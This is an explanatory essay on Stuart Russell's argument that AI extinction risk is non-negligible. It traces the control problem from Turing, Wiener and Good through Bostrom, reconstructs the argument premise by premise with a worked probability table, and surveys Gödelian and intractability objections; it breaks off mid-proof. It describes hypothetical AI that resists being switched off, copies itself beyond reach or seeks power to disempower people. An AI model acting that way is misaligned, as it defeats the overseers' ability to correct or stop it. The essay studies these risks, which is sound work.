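# The Control Problem and the Case for Taking AI Extinction Risk Seriously

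## What the argument says and where it came from

The control problem is the question of how people can keep lasting power over machines more capable than themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has built an argument around it in a book, articles and testimony. He argues that anyone who calls the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) negligible must show either that AI will never reach or pass human level, or that people know how to control AI that does. He concludes that someone who can show neither ought to take the risk seriously.

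The argument leaves the sceptic two options, and both look difficult. The sceptic must either show that AI will never reach human level or have a working solution to the control problem.

Russell put the point most compactly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. People who think the risk is negligible, he wrote, have not explained why superhuman systems "will necessarily remain under human control", and "have not even tried" to explain why nobody will ever develop them. This is a fairly modest criticism of the state of the debate, and a reader could accept all of it and still think extinction unlikely. It includes no probability of disaster, and Russell describes the risks in the same article as "neither minimal nor insuperable".

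The word "necessarily" sets a high bar, since some sceptics would offer only good odds, not a guarantee. "Not even tried" is also a little unfair, because Russell himself discusses people who had said that superhuman AI was impossible or that the idea was meaningless, though he thinks the first group gave no evidence and the second gave a bad argument. Anyone who sets out the reasoning premise by premise also has to add steps that Russell leaves unstated, such as why losing control would lead to extinction.

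### The terms

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Russell has defined it in more than one way. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), which he submitted to a United States Senate forum, requires the machine to match or exceed human capabilities "in every relevant dimension". His *If We Succeed* (2022) emphasizes learning, and describes a system that can quickly learn to do well at any task people do well. A program that only plays chess meets neither definition. A single system that could learn bookkeeping one week and bridge design the next, and do each as well as a good professional, would at least come close.

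Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that clearly exceeds people in the abilities that determine who prevails when aims conflict, such as planning and persuasion. A system that could plan and negotiate better than any government would qualify, but a pocket calculator does not, even though nobody can match its arithmetic.

The control problem is how to ensure that people can still overrule an AI system that plans far better than they do. For example, if an AI runs a country's power grid and each new version plans better than the last, its operators would still need to be able to overrule it in fifty years. One approach is alignment, which means giving an AI aims that do not conflict with human interests. A household assistant that gives weight to its owner's welfare, as well as to finishing the errand, is aligned in this sense, and its owner may seldom need to switch it off. Other approaches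 leave the AI's aims alone and restrict what it can reach, for instance by keeping it off the internet.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. For example, a system's makers would have lost control of it if it were emptying their bank accounts and had copied itself to thousands of computers they could not reach.

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, for example through an engineered disease. Existential risk also includes futures where people survive but permanently lose most of their prospects or their autonomy. In *If We Succeed*, Russell describes one such future, borrowed from E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which machines take over the management of civilisation and people grow steadily feebler. If they could never recover, that would be an existential catastrophe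 even though the species survived. Writers often shift between the two terms. It matters which of the two risks an argument supports, because a sceptic who thinks extinction far-fetched may find gradual decline much easier to believe.

### Why human level serves as the threshold

In *If We Succeed*, Russell derives the control problem from the premise that human intelligence gives people power over the world and other species. People are going to build systems more intelligent than themselves, and will then have to keep power, indefinitely, over things more powerful than they are. While a machine is less capable than its overseers, they can usually foresee what it will do and fix what it gets wrong, but they cannot count on this once it reaches human level. That threshold also matters because designing AI is itself intellectual work, so a machine that matches human designers could help build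 its own successor, and the human level might be a brief stage.

Russell acknowledges, however, that real systems do not advance along a single scale of intelligence. A search engine has a very good memory but cannot plan, while a chess program is the reverse. He concludes that there will be no single moment at which AI overtakes human intelligence. By the time a system was general across every branch of thought, it would almost certainly be far ahead of people in many of them, because computers have such large advantages in speed and memory.

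Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, went further, arguing from the same unevenness that "smarter than humans" means nothing if intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. The reply works, and it also implies that a machine could lead in the abilities that settle a conflict while remaining poor at much else. A sceptic who takes the first way out must therefore show more than that no machine will ever equal people at everything.

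### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, stated the worry in two radio talks in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, given on a BBC discussion programme in Manchester, he predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Russell told the Senate forum that Turing considered the problem insoluble, which is a strong reading of what appears to be a forecast.

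The other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, aired on 15 May 1951 and touches on both halves of the later dilemma. Turing first argued that a thinking machine was possible. A digital computer can imitate any machine in a very wide class, roughly those that take in data and print out results. If the brain is in that class, a computer with the right program will behave like a brain. Turing acknowledged that this requires the brain's behaviour to be predictable by calculation in principle, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied on quantum-mechanical grounds. The computer also needs enough speed and storage, and Turing guessed that it would have to be at least a hundred times as large as the one then running in Manchester. Nobody knew how to write the program, but he was inclined to think that someone would work it out.

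Turing then said that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but that even so, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared the prospect to the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede humanity, but judged the danger from machines much closer. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. Russell takes the passage as a sign that Turing had little faith in the off switch, but Turing neither affirms nor denies that the switch would work. He worries about humanity's loss of standing and does not mention extinction.

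Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a reason why an off switch might fail. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he described checkers programs that learned from past games and, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them. The operator of such a machine does not follow the steps behind its moves and cannot keep up with its pace. So a person with full power to stop it "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and might have drowned before he found the spell to stop it. He also gave the example of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsold stock before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier.

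This led to the sentence that Russell quotes in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on the control problem. When people use a machine they cannot interfere with once it has started, Wiener wrote, they "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire. Russell omits a clause explaining that people cannot interfere because the action is too fast and irrevocable for them to gather the data in time. The danger Wiener describes therefore comes from speed and opacity. He said that machines need not surpass human intelligence to outpace human supervision, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. If he was right, control can fail even when machines are below human level, and a sceptic who relies only on the first way out has not addressed that possibility.

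Wiener also saw a conflict in the goal of control. Slaveholders, he observed, wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". A central question in the modern dispute over alignment is whether this also holds for machines, whose builders choose their aims.

The British statistician I. J. Good raised the possibility of human extinction in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), an IBM research lecture. He reasoned that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Whether it ended in utopia or in "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he thought, was to give them the aim of serving human beings, which would now be called alignment.

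Good's later paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), contains the better-known line that such a machine is the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. A Gizmodo article points out that people who quote the line often omit this proviso, along with the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good therefore thought that not building the machine was also dangerous, and he did not see the need for control as a reason to stop. But his proviso relies on the machine to provide the method of control, so people would need a docile machine before they knew how to keep one docile.

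### Bostrom and the quarrel over timing

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these worries at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called them the control problem. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which counters the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would arrive at good goals by itself. Russell illustrates the thesis with a self-driving car. Making the car a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses that are divisible by 17. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), a review of *Human Compatible*, much of Bostrom's book consists of examples in which an apparently sensible restriction on a machine's goal fails to make the machine safe.

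Critics mostly answered that the machines were a long way off. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked colleagues when superintelligence would arrive, found that 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years", and concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had asked about dates, not danger, and that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". When Bostrom surveyed the hundred most cited AI researchers about the danger, more than half of those who responded gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Opinion surveys cannot settle whether the danger is real, but the exchange did separate two claims that are easy to confuse, "not soon" and "never". Only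 "never" lets a sceptic reject the argument by denying that such machines will be built.

Dafoe and Russell also use Chernobyl to suggest that it is unwise to claim that a powerful technology carries no risk, and the history of nuclear physics to suggest that it is unwise to claim that such a technology will never arrive. These warnings are already close to the dilemma of 2019, except that the first concerns risk in general and does not yet require the sceptic to offer a method of control.

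### The bus driver

Russell had raised the theme in November 2013, in a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London to an audience mostly of retired people without scientific training. He told them that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. He writes in *Human Compatible* that AI researchers had always aimed at human-level or superhuman AI but had given little or no thought to what would happen if they achieved it.

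The book recounts how Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, told a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who hoped to draw power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a physicist who had recently fled Nazi Germany, read the report in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk, and conceived the neutron-induced nuclear chain reaction. Russell concludes that betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy when so much is at stake. One episode doesn't fully support that conclusion, since people have also bet against perpetual-motion machines and been right. But it does show that an expert's confident claim that something will never happen is worth little when no known law of nature supports it.

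In a comparison that has become attached to the argument, Russell likens AI researchers who deny that their field can reach its own long-term goal to a bus driver with all of humanity on board. The driver admits to heading for a cliff as hard as he can, but adds, "trust me, we'll run out of gas before we get there!" He may be right, but Russell objects that he is staking everyone's life on it, gives no reason, and doesn't slow down. The comparison is harsh, and it is aimed at researchers who work towards human-level AI while denying that it will come. It has less force against sceptics who aren't building AI. It also assumes that reaching the goal without a means of control would be disastrous, which is one of the points in dispute.

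In the *IEEE Spectrum* article, which is based on a chapter of the book, Russell answers many objections, two of which bear closely on the dilemma. The first is that superhuman AI is too far off to worry about. Russell replies that the right time to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on how distant the problem is. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work. The second objection is that people can just switch the machine off. Russell replies that a superintelligent system would have foreseen the attempt and taken steps to prevent it, whatever its goal, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. This goes further than Wiener's argument that the operator does not know when to reach for the switch, since Russell argues that the switch would fail even if the operator did know. His stronger claim depends on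 the machine single-mindedly pursuing a fixed objective. Russell thinks researchers could instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want and would therefore accept correction.

Russell's conclusion is narrower than the imagery suggests. Slate Star Codex notes that he assumes neither a sudden leap in capability nor any exotic weapon, and that he defends a much weaker claim than those Bostrom concentrates on. In his 2023 Senate statement, Russell also put the burden of proof on developers, asking that they show regulators their systems are safe before releasing them.

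In 2019 Russell's own timeline for superintelligent AI was "say eighty years", according to a passage of his book quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible*. Four years later he told the Senate forum that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year now thought human-level AI was much closer than they had before. In late 2026, amid new calls to slow AI development, sceptics can rely far less on the argument that such systems are a long way off. They have to explain what will keep people in control of the systems companies are trying to build now.

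## The argument premise by premise

Russell's argument is one sentence long, so it leaves much unsaid, as is normal in this debate. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to analyse 1,943 conclusions drawn by guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast, and found that 76 per cent rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated more than nine in ten of their factual claims and forecasts, but left about a third of their causal claims and over 40 per cent of their value judgements implicit.

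The dilemma has much the same pattern. Russell states two premises, both about what sceptics have failed to show. For the conclusion to follow, a reader has to supply three more, which appear here as premises 3 to 5:

1. Nobody has shown that people will never build superhuman AI.
2. Nobody has shown that people will keep control of superhuman AI if they build it.
3. Uncontrolled superhuman AI could cause human extinction.
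4. The only ways to show that it will not do so are to show that people will never build superhuman AI, or that they will keep control of it.
5. If something could cause human extinction, and nobody has shown that it will not, nobody may treat the risk as negligible.

Conclusion: nobody may treat the risk of extinction from AI as negligible.

The premises refer to superhuman AI rather than Russell's human-level threshold, because a machine only as capable as people would not obviously win a conflict with them.

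With all five premises, the argument is valid: if the premises are true, the conclusion must be too. Uncontrolled superhuman AI could kill everyone (premise 3). Only two things could show that it won't (premise 4), and nobody has established either one (premises 1 and 2). So, by premise 5, nobody may treat the risk as negligible.

Without premise 3, the conclusion does not follow. Machines might escape all oversight and do terrible damage, yet be unable to kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, since people live in many places and in very different circumstances, and some might adapt. The paper concludes that extinction needs its own argument, beyond the argument that AI could cause extreme harm.

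Premise 4 rules out any other guarantee of safety. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested a possible one in a 2024 interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). She did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the belief that killing all humans is wrong. If she could show this, people would be safe from a machine they could not stop, and the sceptic could reject the argument without taking either of Russell's ways out.

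Premise 5 is a rule about how to treat dangers that nobody has ruled out, and people don't follow it everywhere. Nobody has shown that a hostile alien civilisation will not arrive next year, but few people think they need to rule this out before ignoring it. A sceptic could accept the other four premises and treat uncontrolled AI the same way.

Under the argument, dismissing the risk requires either a solution to the control problem or proof that AI will never reach human level, but neither would be sufficient. Even if the control problem were solved, people could use an obedient AI to design a plague. Sienicki and Sienicki note that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended. Wiener's warning about speed implies that AI could be dangerous even if it never reached human level.

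### The weak conclusion and the strong one

The conclusion that the risk is not negligible is weak, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent can accept it as readily as someone who puts it at 90 per cent. The five premises cannot support the stronger conclusion that extinction is likely. A doctor who cannot show that a lump is harmless has good reason to order a biopsy, but cannot yet diagnose cancer. Similarly, the lack of a known method of control is a reason for concern, but it does not establish that control will fail.

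Opinions are spread widely across this range. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes a small but vocal group who regard extinction as the default outcome of advanced AI, others who think catastrophe is unlikely but worth taking seriously, and others who doubt that the risk is even that large. The review treats the main questions as unsettled.

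Russell draws the weak conclusion. Fortune (2026) reported his warning that AI systems could eventually overpower their creators and leave human civilisation as "collateral damage", which is still a claim about possibility. The research group AI Impacts also stops at the weak conclusion, although its premises look stronger. The premises of its *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* are that some superhuman systems will have goals, that those goals will be bad enough to cause extinction, and that the systems will probably achieve them. If all three were certain, disaster would be likely by default. But AI Impacts gives each premise only "substantial probability", and therefore calls the conclusion "non-negligible".

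The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, defends the strong conclusion. *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI reasons that AI will not stop at human level, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such systems would be lethal. Even this forecast is conditional on people building the systems. MIRI hopes they won't, and it thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe.

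The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a more formal version, with premises and a conclusion, and Bensinger's *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) replies with five premises. The first is that, without a breakthrough in alignment, early AI systems that can reason about the hard sciences as well as humans can will not value human survival. The second is that systems that do not value it will want to kill everyone if they can, and the third is that developers will make them capable enough to do so. The fourth is that these systems will very likely kill everyone if breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to arrive in time, and the fifth is that such breakthroughs are very unlikely. Bensinger calls the deductive form artificial, since people who expect ruin reached that view by weighing many pieces of evidence. His premises give a critic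 much more to attack than Russell's two, because they are positive claims about what machines will want and what developers will do, while Russell's are only that nobody has shown something. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) outlines the case, starting with the claim that superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed, and then sets out the holes she sees in it.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes a strong position for a different reason. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that the control problem has no solution and that the best anyone can hope for is safer AI. In a shorter article for Daily Philosophy, *The Uncontrollability of AI*, he writes of "an almost guaranteed event with the potential to cause an existential catastrophe". He means that, without an effective safety programme, the creation of misaligned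 AI is almost guaranteed, but he claims only that it could cause a catastrophe. To conclude that extinction is probable, he would need a stronger version of premise 3, that uncontrolled AI would probably kill everyone.

### Three meanings of "show"

Showing that AI is safe could mean proving it, establishing it with high confidence, or giving a plausible account of how things will go well. Russell's wording is ambiguous, since "necessarily" suggests proof, while "have not even tried" suggests that sceptics lack even a plausible account. The strength of the dilemma depends on which meaning the reader chooses. The reader has to keep to that meaning throughout, because sceptics who lack a proof may still have good reasons to think AI is safe.

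If "show" means "prove", premises 1 and 2 are very hard to deny, since nobody has a proof of either kind. Yampolskiy sets this standard. He says that nobody has published a mathematical proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable, and that anything short of complete safety is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. In his podcast interview, as Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, he compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine and said that guaranteeing it would be like writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it that way for a century or more. He added that existential risks, unlike ordinary computer security failures, allow no second chance. The lack of a second chance is a good reason to demand more evidence than usual, but not to require proof. If proof were required, premise 5 would also prevent anyone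 from dismissing the aliens, and a sceptic who never claimed to have a proof can reject it.

If a plausible account is enough, premise 5 becomes very easy to accept, because a person who cannot even describe how things might go well should not dismiss the danger. But premise 2 is then harder to defend, because some sceptics do have such an account. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, gave one on the same podcast. In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction, he expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, which will block such attempts much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He adds that new technologies have always prompted countermeasures, and that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. This counts as an account even if one doubts all of it, but it would not justify calling the risk negligible, because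 there are plausible accounts of disaster too. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments for catastrophic risk as attempts to establish plausibility, and plausible accounts on both sides leave the question open.

High confidence seems to be the best reading. Premises 1 and 2 then become claims about the state of the evidence, which a sceptic can dispute by producing more evidence. Premise 5 also looks reasonable, at least to people who think that dismissing a danger to everyone alive requires being very sure. How sure someone must be depends on how small a risk people may ignore, and on some arithmetic.

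### A worked example

Let *p* be a person's credence, or degree of belief, that nobody will ever build superhuman AI. Let *q* be their credence that people will control it if they do build it, and *r* their credence that everyone will die if people build it and lose control. The risk of extinction by this route is then

risk = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) × *r*.

A fairly relaxed observer might think there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will eventually build superhuman AI, a 10 per cent chance that people would fail to control it, and a 20 per cent chance that losing control would mean extinction. The risk of extinction is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 per cent, which most people would not call negligible.

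Suppose that "negligible" means one in a million. I took this figure from The New World, which reports Russell as saying that people accept that annual risk of a nuclear meltdown. The table gives some ways to reach it.

| | *p* (never built) | *q* (controlled if built) | *r* (extinction if control fails) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 in 100 |
| More confidence in control | 0.5 | 0.99999 | 0.2 | 1 in a million |
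| More confidence that nobody builds it | 0.99995 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 in a million |
| Less belief that losing control is fatal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.00002 | 1 in a million |
| Fairly high confidence on all three | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 in a million |

To get there through control alone, the observer must raise *q* from 0.9 to 0.99999, which leaves a one in 100,000 chance that control fails. Few people have that much confidence in any untried technology. The dilemma is most persuasive here, because ordinary optimism about control falls far short of what the observer needs.

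The last two rows of the table are more awkward for Russell. If *r* is one in 50,000, the risk is one in a million, even though the observer's views about building and controlling AI have not changed. The risk can never exceed *r*, so even someone certain that people would build superhuman AI and lose control of it could call the extinction risk negligible if *r* were small enough. Such a person needs neither way out, so the dilemma depends heavily on premise 3.

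A very small *r* is hard to defend, however. Suppose a sceptic estimates *r* at one in 50,000 but admits a 10 per cent chance that the people who say 0.2 are right. The average is then about 0.02, and the overall risk rises to one in a thousand. To keep *r* tiny, the sceptic has to be almost certain that the more worried people are mistaken. Also, *r* refers only to extinction, and the corresponding figure for existential catastrophe will be higher. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives a 95 per cent probability that permanent, unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. With that figure in place of 0.2, the observer's 1 per cent becomes nearly 5 per cent.

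The final row also causes difficulty for premise 4. This sceptic is 99 per cent confident that nobody will build superhuman AI, that it would be controlled if built, and that humanity would survive if it were not controlled. Each figure is far short of the near-certainty in the rows above, but the three 1 per cent doubts multiply to one in a million. Several moderately good reasons can therefore justify as much confidence as one excellent reason, provided that each remains good after the others have failed. This condition is hard to meet. Someone who was 99 per cent sure that nobody would build superhuman AI, and then learned that somebody had, would have been badly wrong about the technology and should become less sure about control as well. Carlsmith warns that people can treat the steps as more independent than they are because they fail to imagine properly that the earlier ones have come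 true.

His report contains the best-known calculation of this kind. In its short version, he gives a 65 per cent chance that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Given that, he puts the chance at 35 per cent that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. Given both, he gives a 20 per cent chance that the unsafe ones will disempower people on the scale of an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the three gives about 5 per cent, as does a longer version with six premises. By May 2022, a year after publishing the report, he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

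Carlsmith says that readers should treat these numbers as very rough. When he tried low and high values for his six premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He adds that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the total. The product is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. The formula with *p*, *q* and *r* gives a lower bound too, because it leaves out misuse and machines below the superhuman level.

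The formula also makes it easier to compare the authors. MIRI's forecast amounts to a low *q* and a high *r*, and it leaves *p* open because MIRI wants people not to build the machines. Yampolskiy argues that *q* is close to zero. Russell's premises do not commit him to particular numbers, only to the view that nobody has justified values extreme enough to make the product negligible. AI Impacts similarly says that whether its own argument succeeds is "a quantitative question, not an analytical one".

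### Replies that miss

Some common replies to Russell address whether people will build superhuman AI or whether they can control it, even if they don't succeed. "We can always just switch it off" is a claim about control. So is the psychologist Steven Pinker's view that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will eliminate the serious risks from AI. Russell answers that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what might go wrong. Other replies have no bearing on either question.

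Russell lists three objections that he thinks hardly merit refutation. The first is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. But calculators cannot make plans, so they are no evidence about machines that can. The second is that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so none ever will. That record includes no superhuman machines, and by the same reasoning someone in 1944 could have concluded that a single bomb could not destroy a city. The third, apparently meant to show that superhuman AI is impossible, is that intelligence, like every physical quantity, cannot be infinite. But a machine does not need infinite intelligence to plan better than people.

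Other replies are about the people who raise the alarm. Oren Etzioni, for example, compared Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell replies that Turing, Wiener and Good are hard to dismiss as ignorant of computers, and that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control a fission reaction. Even if the charge were fair, it would not refute any of the five premises. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collects many such labels, including "technopanic" and "Frankenstein complex". He then argues similarly against the sceptics, attributing some scepticism to researchers' salaries and stock options. Russell likewise suspects tribalism in AI researchers who say that superhuman AI is impossible. These suspicions may be correct, but they don't show that the sceptics are wrong.

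Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues set this out as a formal argument. Its premises are that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions and draws politicians towards future problems, and that these effects take attention away from present harms. They find no evidence that such talk caused the investment boom, which they think ChatGPT explains more simply. The argument's conclusion is also only about where attention goes, so even if it is sound, the risk of extinction could still be 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

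Finally, Etzioni and Mark Zuckerberg object that people who dwell on the dangers forget the benefits, such as fewer car accidents and better medical diagnosis. Russell answers that nobody would be building AI without the benefits, so there would be no danger to discuss, and that there will be no benefits if people fail to deal with the risks. He points to nuclear power, where the world added about a tenth as much net capacity a year between 1991 and 2010 as it had just before Chernobyl. His claim that there will be no benefits goes too far, since people could enjoy safer cars for decades before anything went wrong. But the benefits bear only on whether the risk is worth taking, and someone who weighs them against the chance of extinction is no longer treating that chance as negligible.

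## Can anyone show that AI will never reach human level?

Some AI researchers have called superhuman AI impossible without giving a reason. AI100, a long-running Stanford University study of the field, stated in its first report that a race of superhuman robots was not "on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell found no evidence for this in the report. He compared the statement to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He also asked what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

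It is hard to show that AI will never reach human level. Brains evolved under tight limits on size and energy, so it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had produced the best thinking machine that physics allows. Still, a few philosophers and scientists have argued that AI never will, drawing on logic, the theory of computation and the physics of complex systems. If one of these arguments is right, a sceptic can reject the case for extinction risk without discussing control.

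A machine could differ from a human mind in many ways and still plan, persuade and do research well enough to prevail over people. An argument that no machine can copy the human mind therefore does not rule out such a machine.

### Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these arguments uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel showed that for any consistent system capable of simple arithmetic, one can write a formula that means, in effect, "This formula is unprovable in the system." If the system proved the formula, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the formula. Since the formula states exactly this, it is true.

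Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that minds are not machines. He reasoned that a machine has only a finite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. Somebody could write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system, and any truth of arithmetic the machine produced would be a theorem of that system. So the machine can never produce the system's Gödel formula, although a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true. Adding the formula as a new axiom creates a different machine with its own Gödel formula. Even a machine that kept adding such formulas automatically would have to follow some finite rule, and Lucas thought a mind could always take that rule into account and recognize another true formula that the machine could not produce.

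The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* quotes Lucas as later saying that he was offering "a schema for constructing a disproof" rather than "a simple knock-down proof" of the mind's superiority. An opponent has to name a particular machine, and Lucas then finds the formula it cannot produce.

The physicist Roger Penrose developed a variant, described in Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound. Let F′ be F plus the assumption that she is F. She knows that F′ is also sound, so she can see that its Gödel formula is true. But F′ cannot prove that formula, even though it should contain everything she can work out on the assumption that she is F. So F does not capture all of her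 reasoning.

Both versions assume that people can tell which systems are consistent or sound. In *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, Raatikainen explains the standard objection, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960. Gödel's theorem shows only that the formula is true *if* the system is consistent. To know that the formula is true, a person must first know that the system is consistent, which is often far from obvious. People can be almost certain that elementary arithmetic is consistent, but there is some room for doubt about the standard axioms of set theory. When logicians add ever stronger axioms about infinity, the only evidence of consistency may be that nobody has found a contradiction so far.

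Raatikainen also shows how much power Lucas attributes to the human mind. Someone who could always tell whether a system was consistent could also settle any claim that all numbers have a certain property, as long as a computer could check the property for each number. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is equivalent to a claim of this kind. Mathematicians failed to settle it for 167 years, until it was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. People evidently don't have the power that Lucas's argument requires.

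Gödel's theorem does refute the view that a person can point to a specific formal system and know with mathematical certainty both that it matches her own mind and that it is consistent. Hardly anyone needs to hold this view. Raatikainen thinks there may well be a consistent system that proves everything people could ever prove but is too complicated for them to tell whether it is consistent. An engineer could build a machine that worked like that even if no one could write down its Gödel formula and see that it was true.

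This dispute hardly matters to the question of danger, because a machine could design a weapon or take over a bank without proving its own Gödel formula. Lucas also conceded almost everything that Russell's argument requires. He expected people to build machines one day that outdid human minds, perhaps "in nearly all respects", and he called the question that stumps them "rather niggling, even trivial". Turing had already objected that catching out one machine in this way is a petty triumph. Lucas replied that he did not care which was superior and wanted to know whether minds and machines are the same, which is a reasonable question for a philosopher of mind.

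### Is learning from human behaviour intractable?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought is a form of computation and that a machine with a human-like mind is therefore possible in principle. But they claim to prove that nobody can produce one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the work needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is intractable if the work doubles with every extra bit of input, and 100 bits then already require more than 10<sup>30</sup> steps.

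The proof begins with an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She can collect as many examples as she likes, without errors or bias, and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The proof also assumes that a suitable program exists and fits in her computer's memory.

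Van Rooij and colleagues call her task AI-by-Learning and set her a very low standard. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>s</sub> the ones that people might show in situation *s*. Her program *A* has to satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>s</sub>| / |*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *n* measures how much information it takes to describe a situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 100 possible behaviours and people might show any of five, a guesser is right 5 per cent of the time and Dr. Ingenia's program must do slightly better. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations become more complicated, though no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. She does not even have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible in the same sense.

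To show that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues use an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets strings of *n* bits, each with a one-bit answer, and a guarantee that either some small, fast program predicts every answer correctly or no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than a vanishingly small margin. The solver has to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so far apart. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

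The proof then runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some method solves AI-by-Learning efficiently.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, and treat its bit strings as situations and its answers as behaviours.
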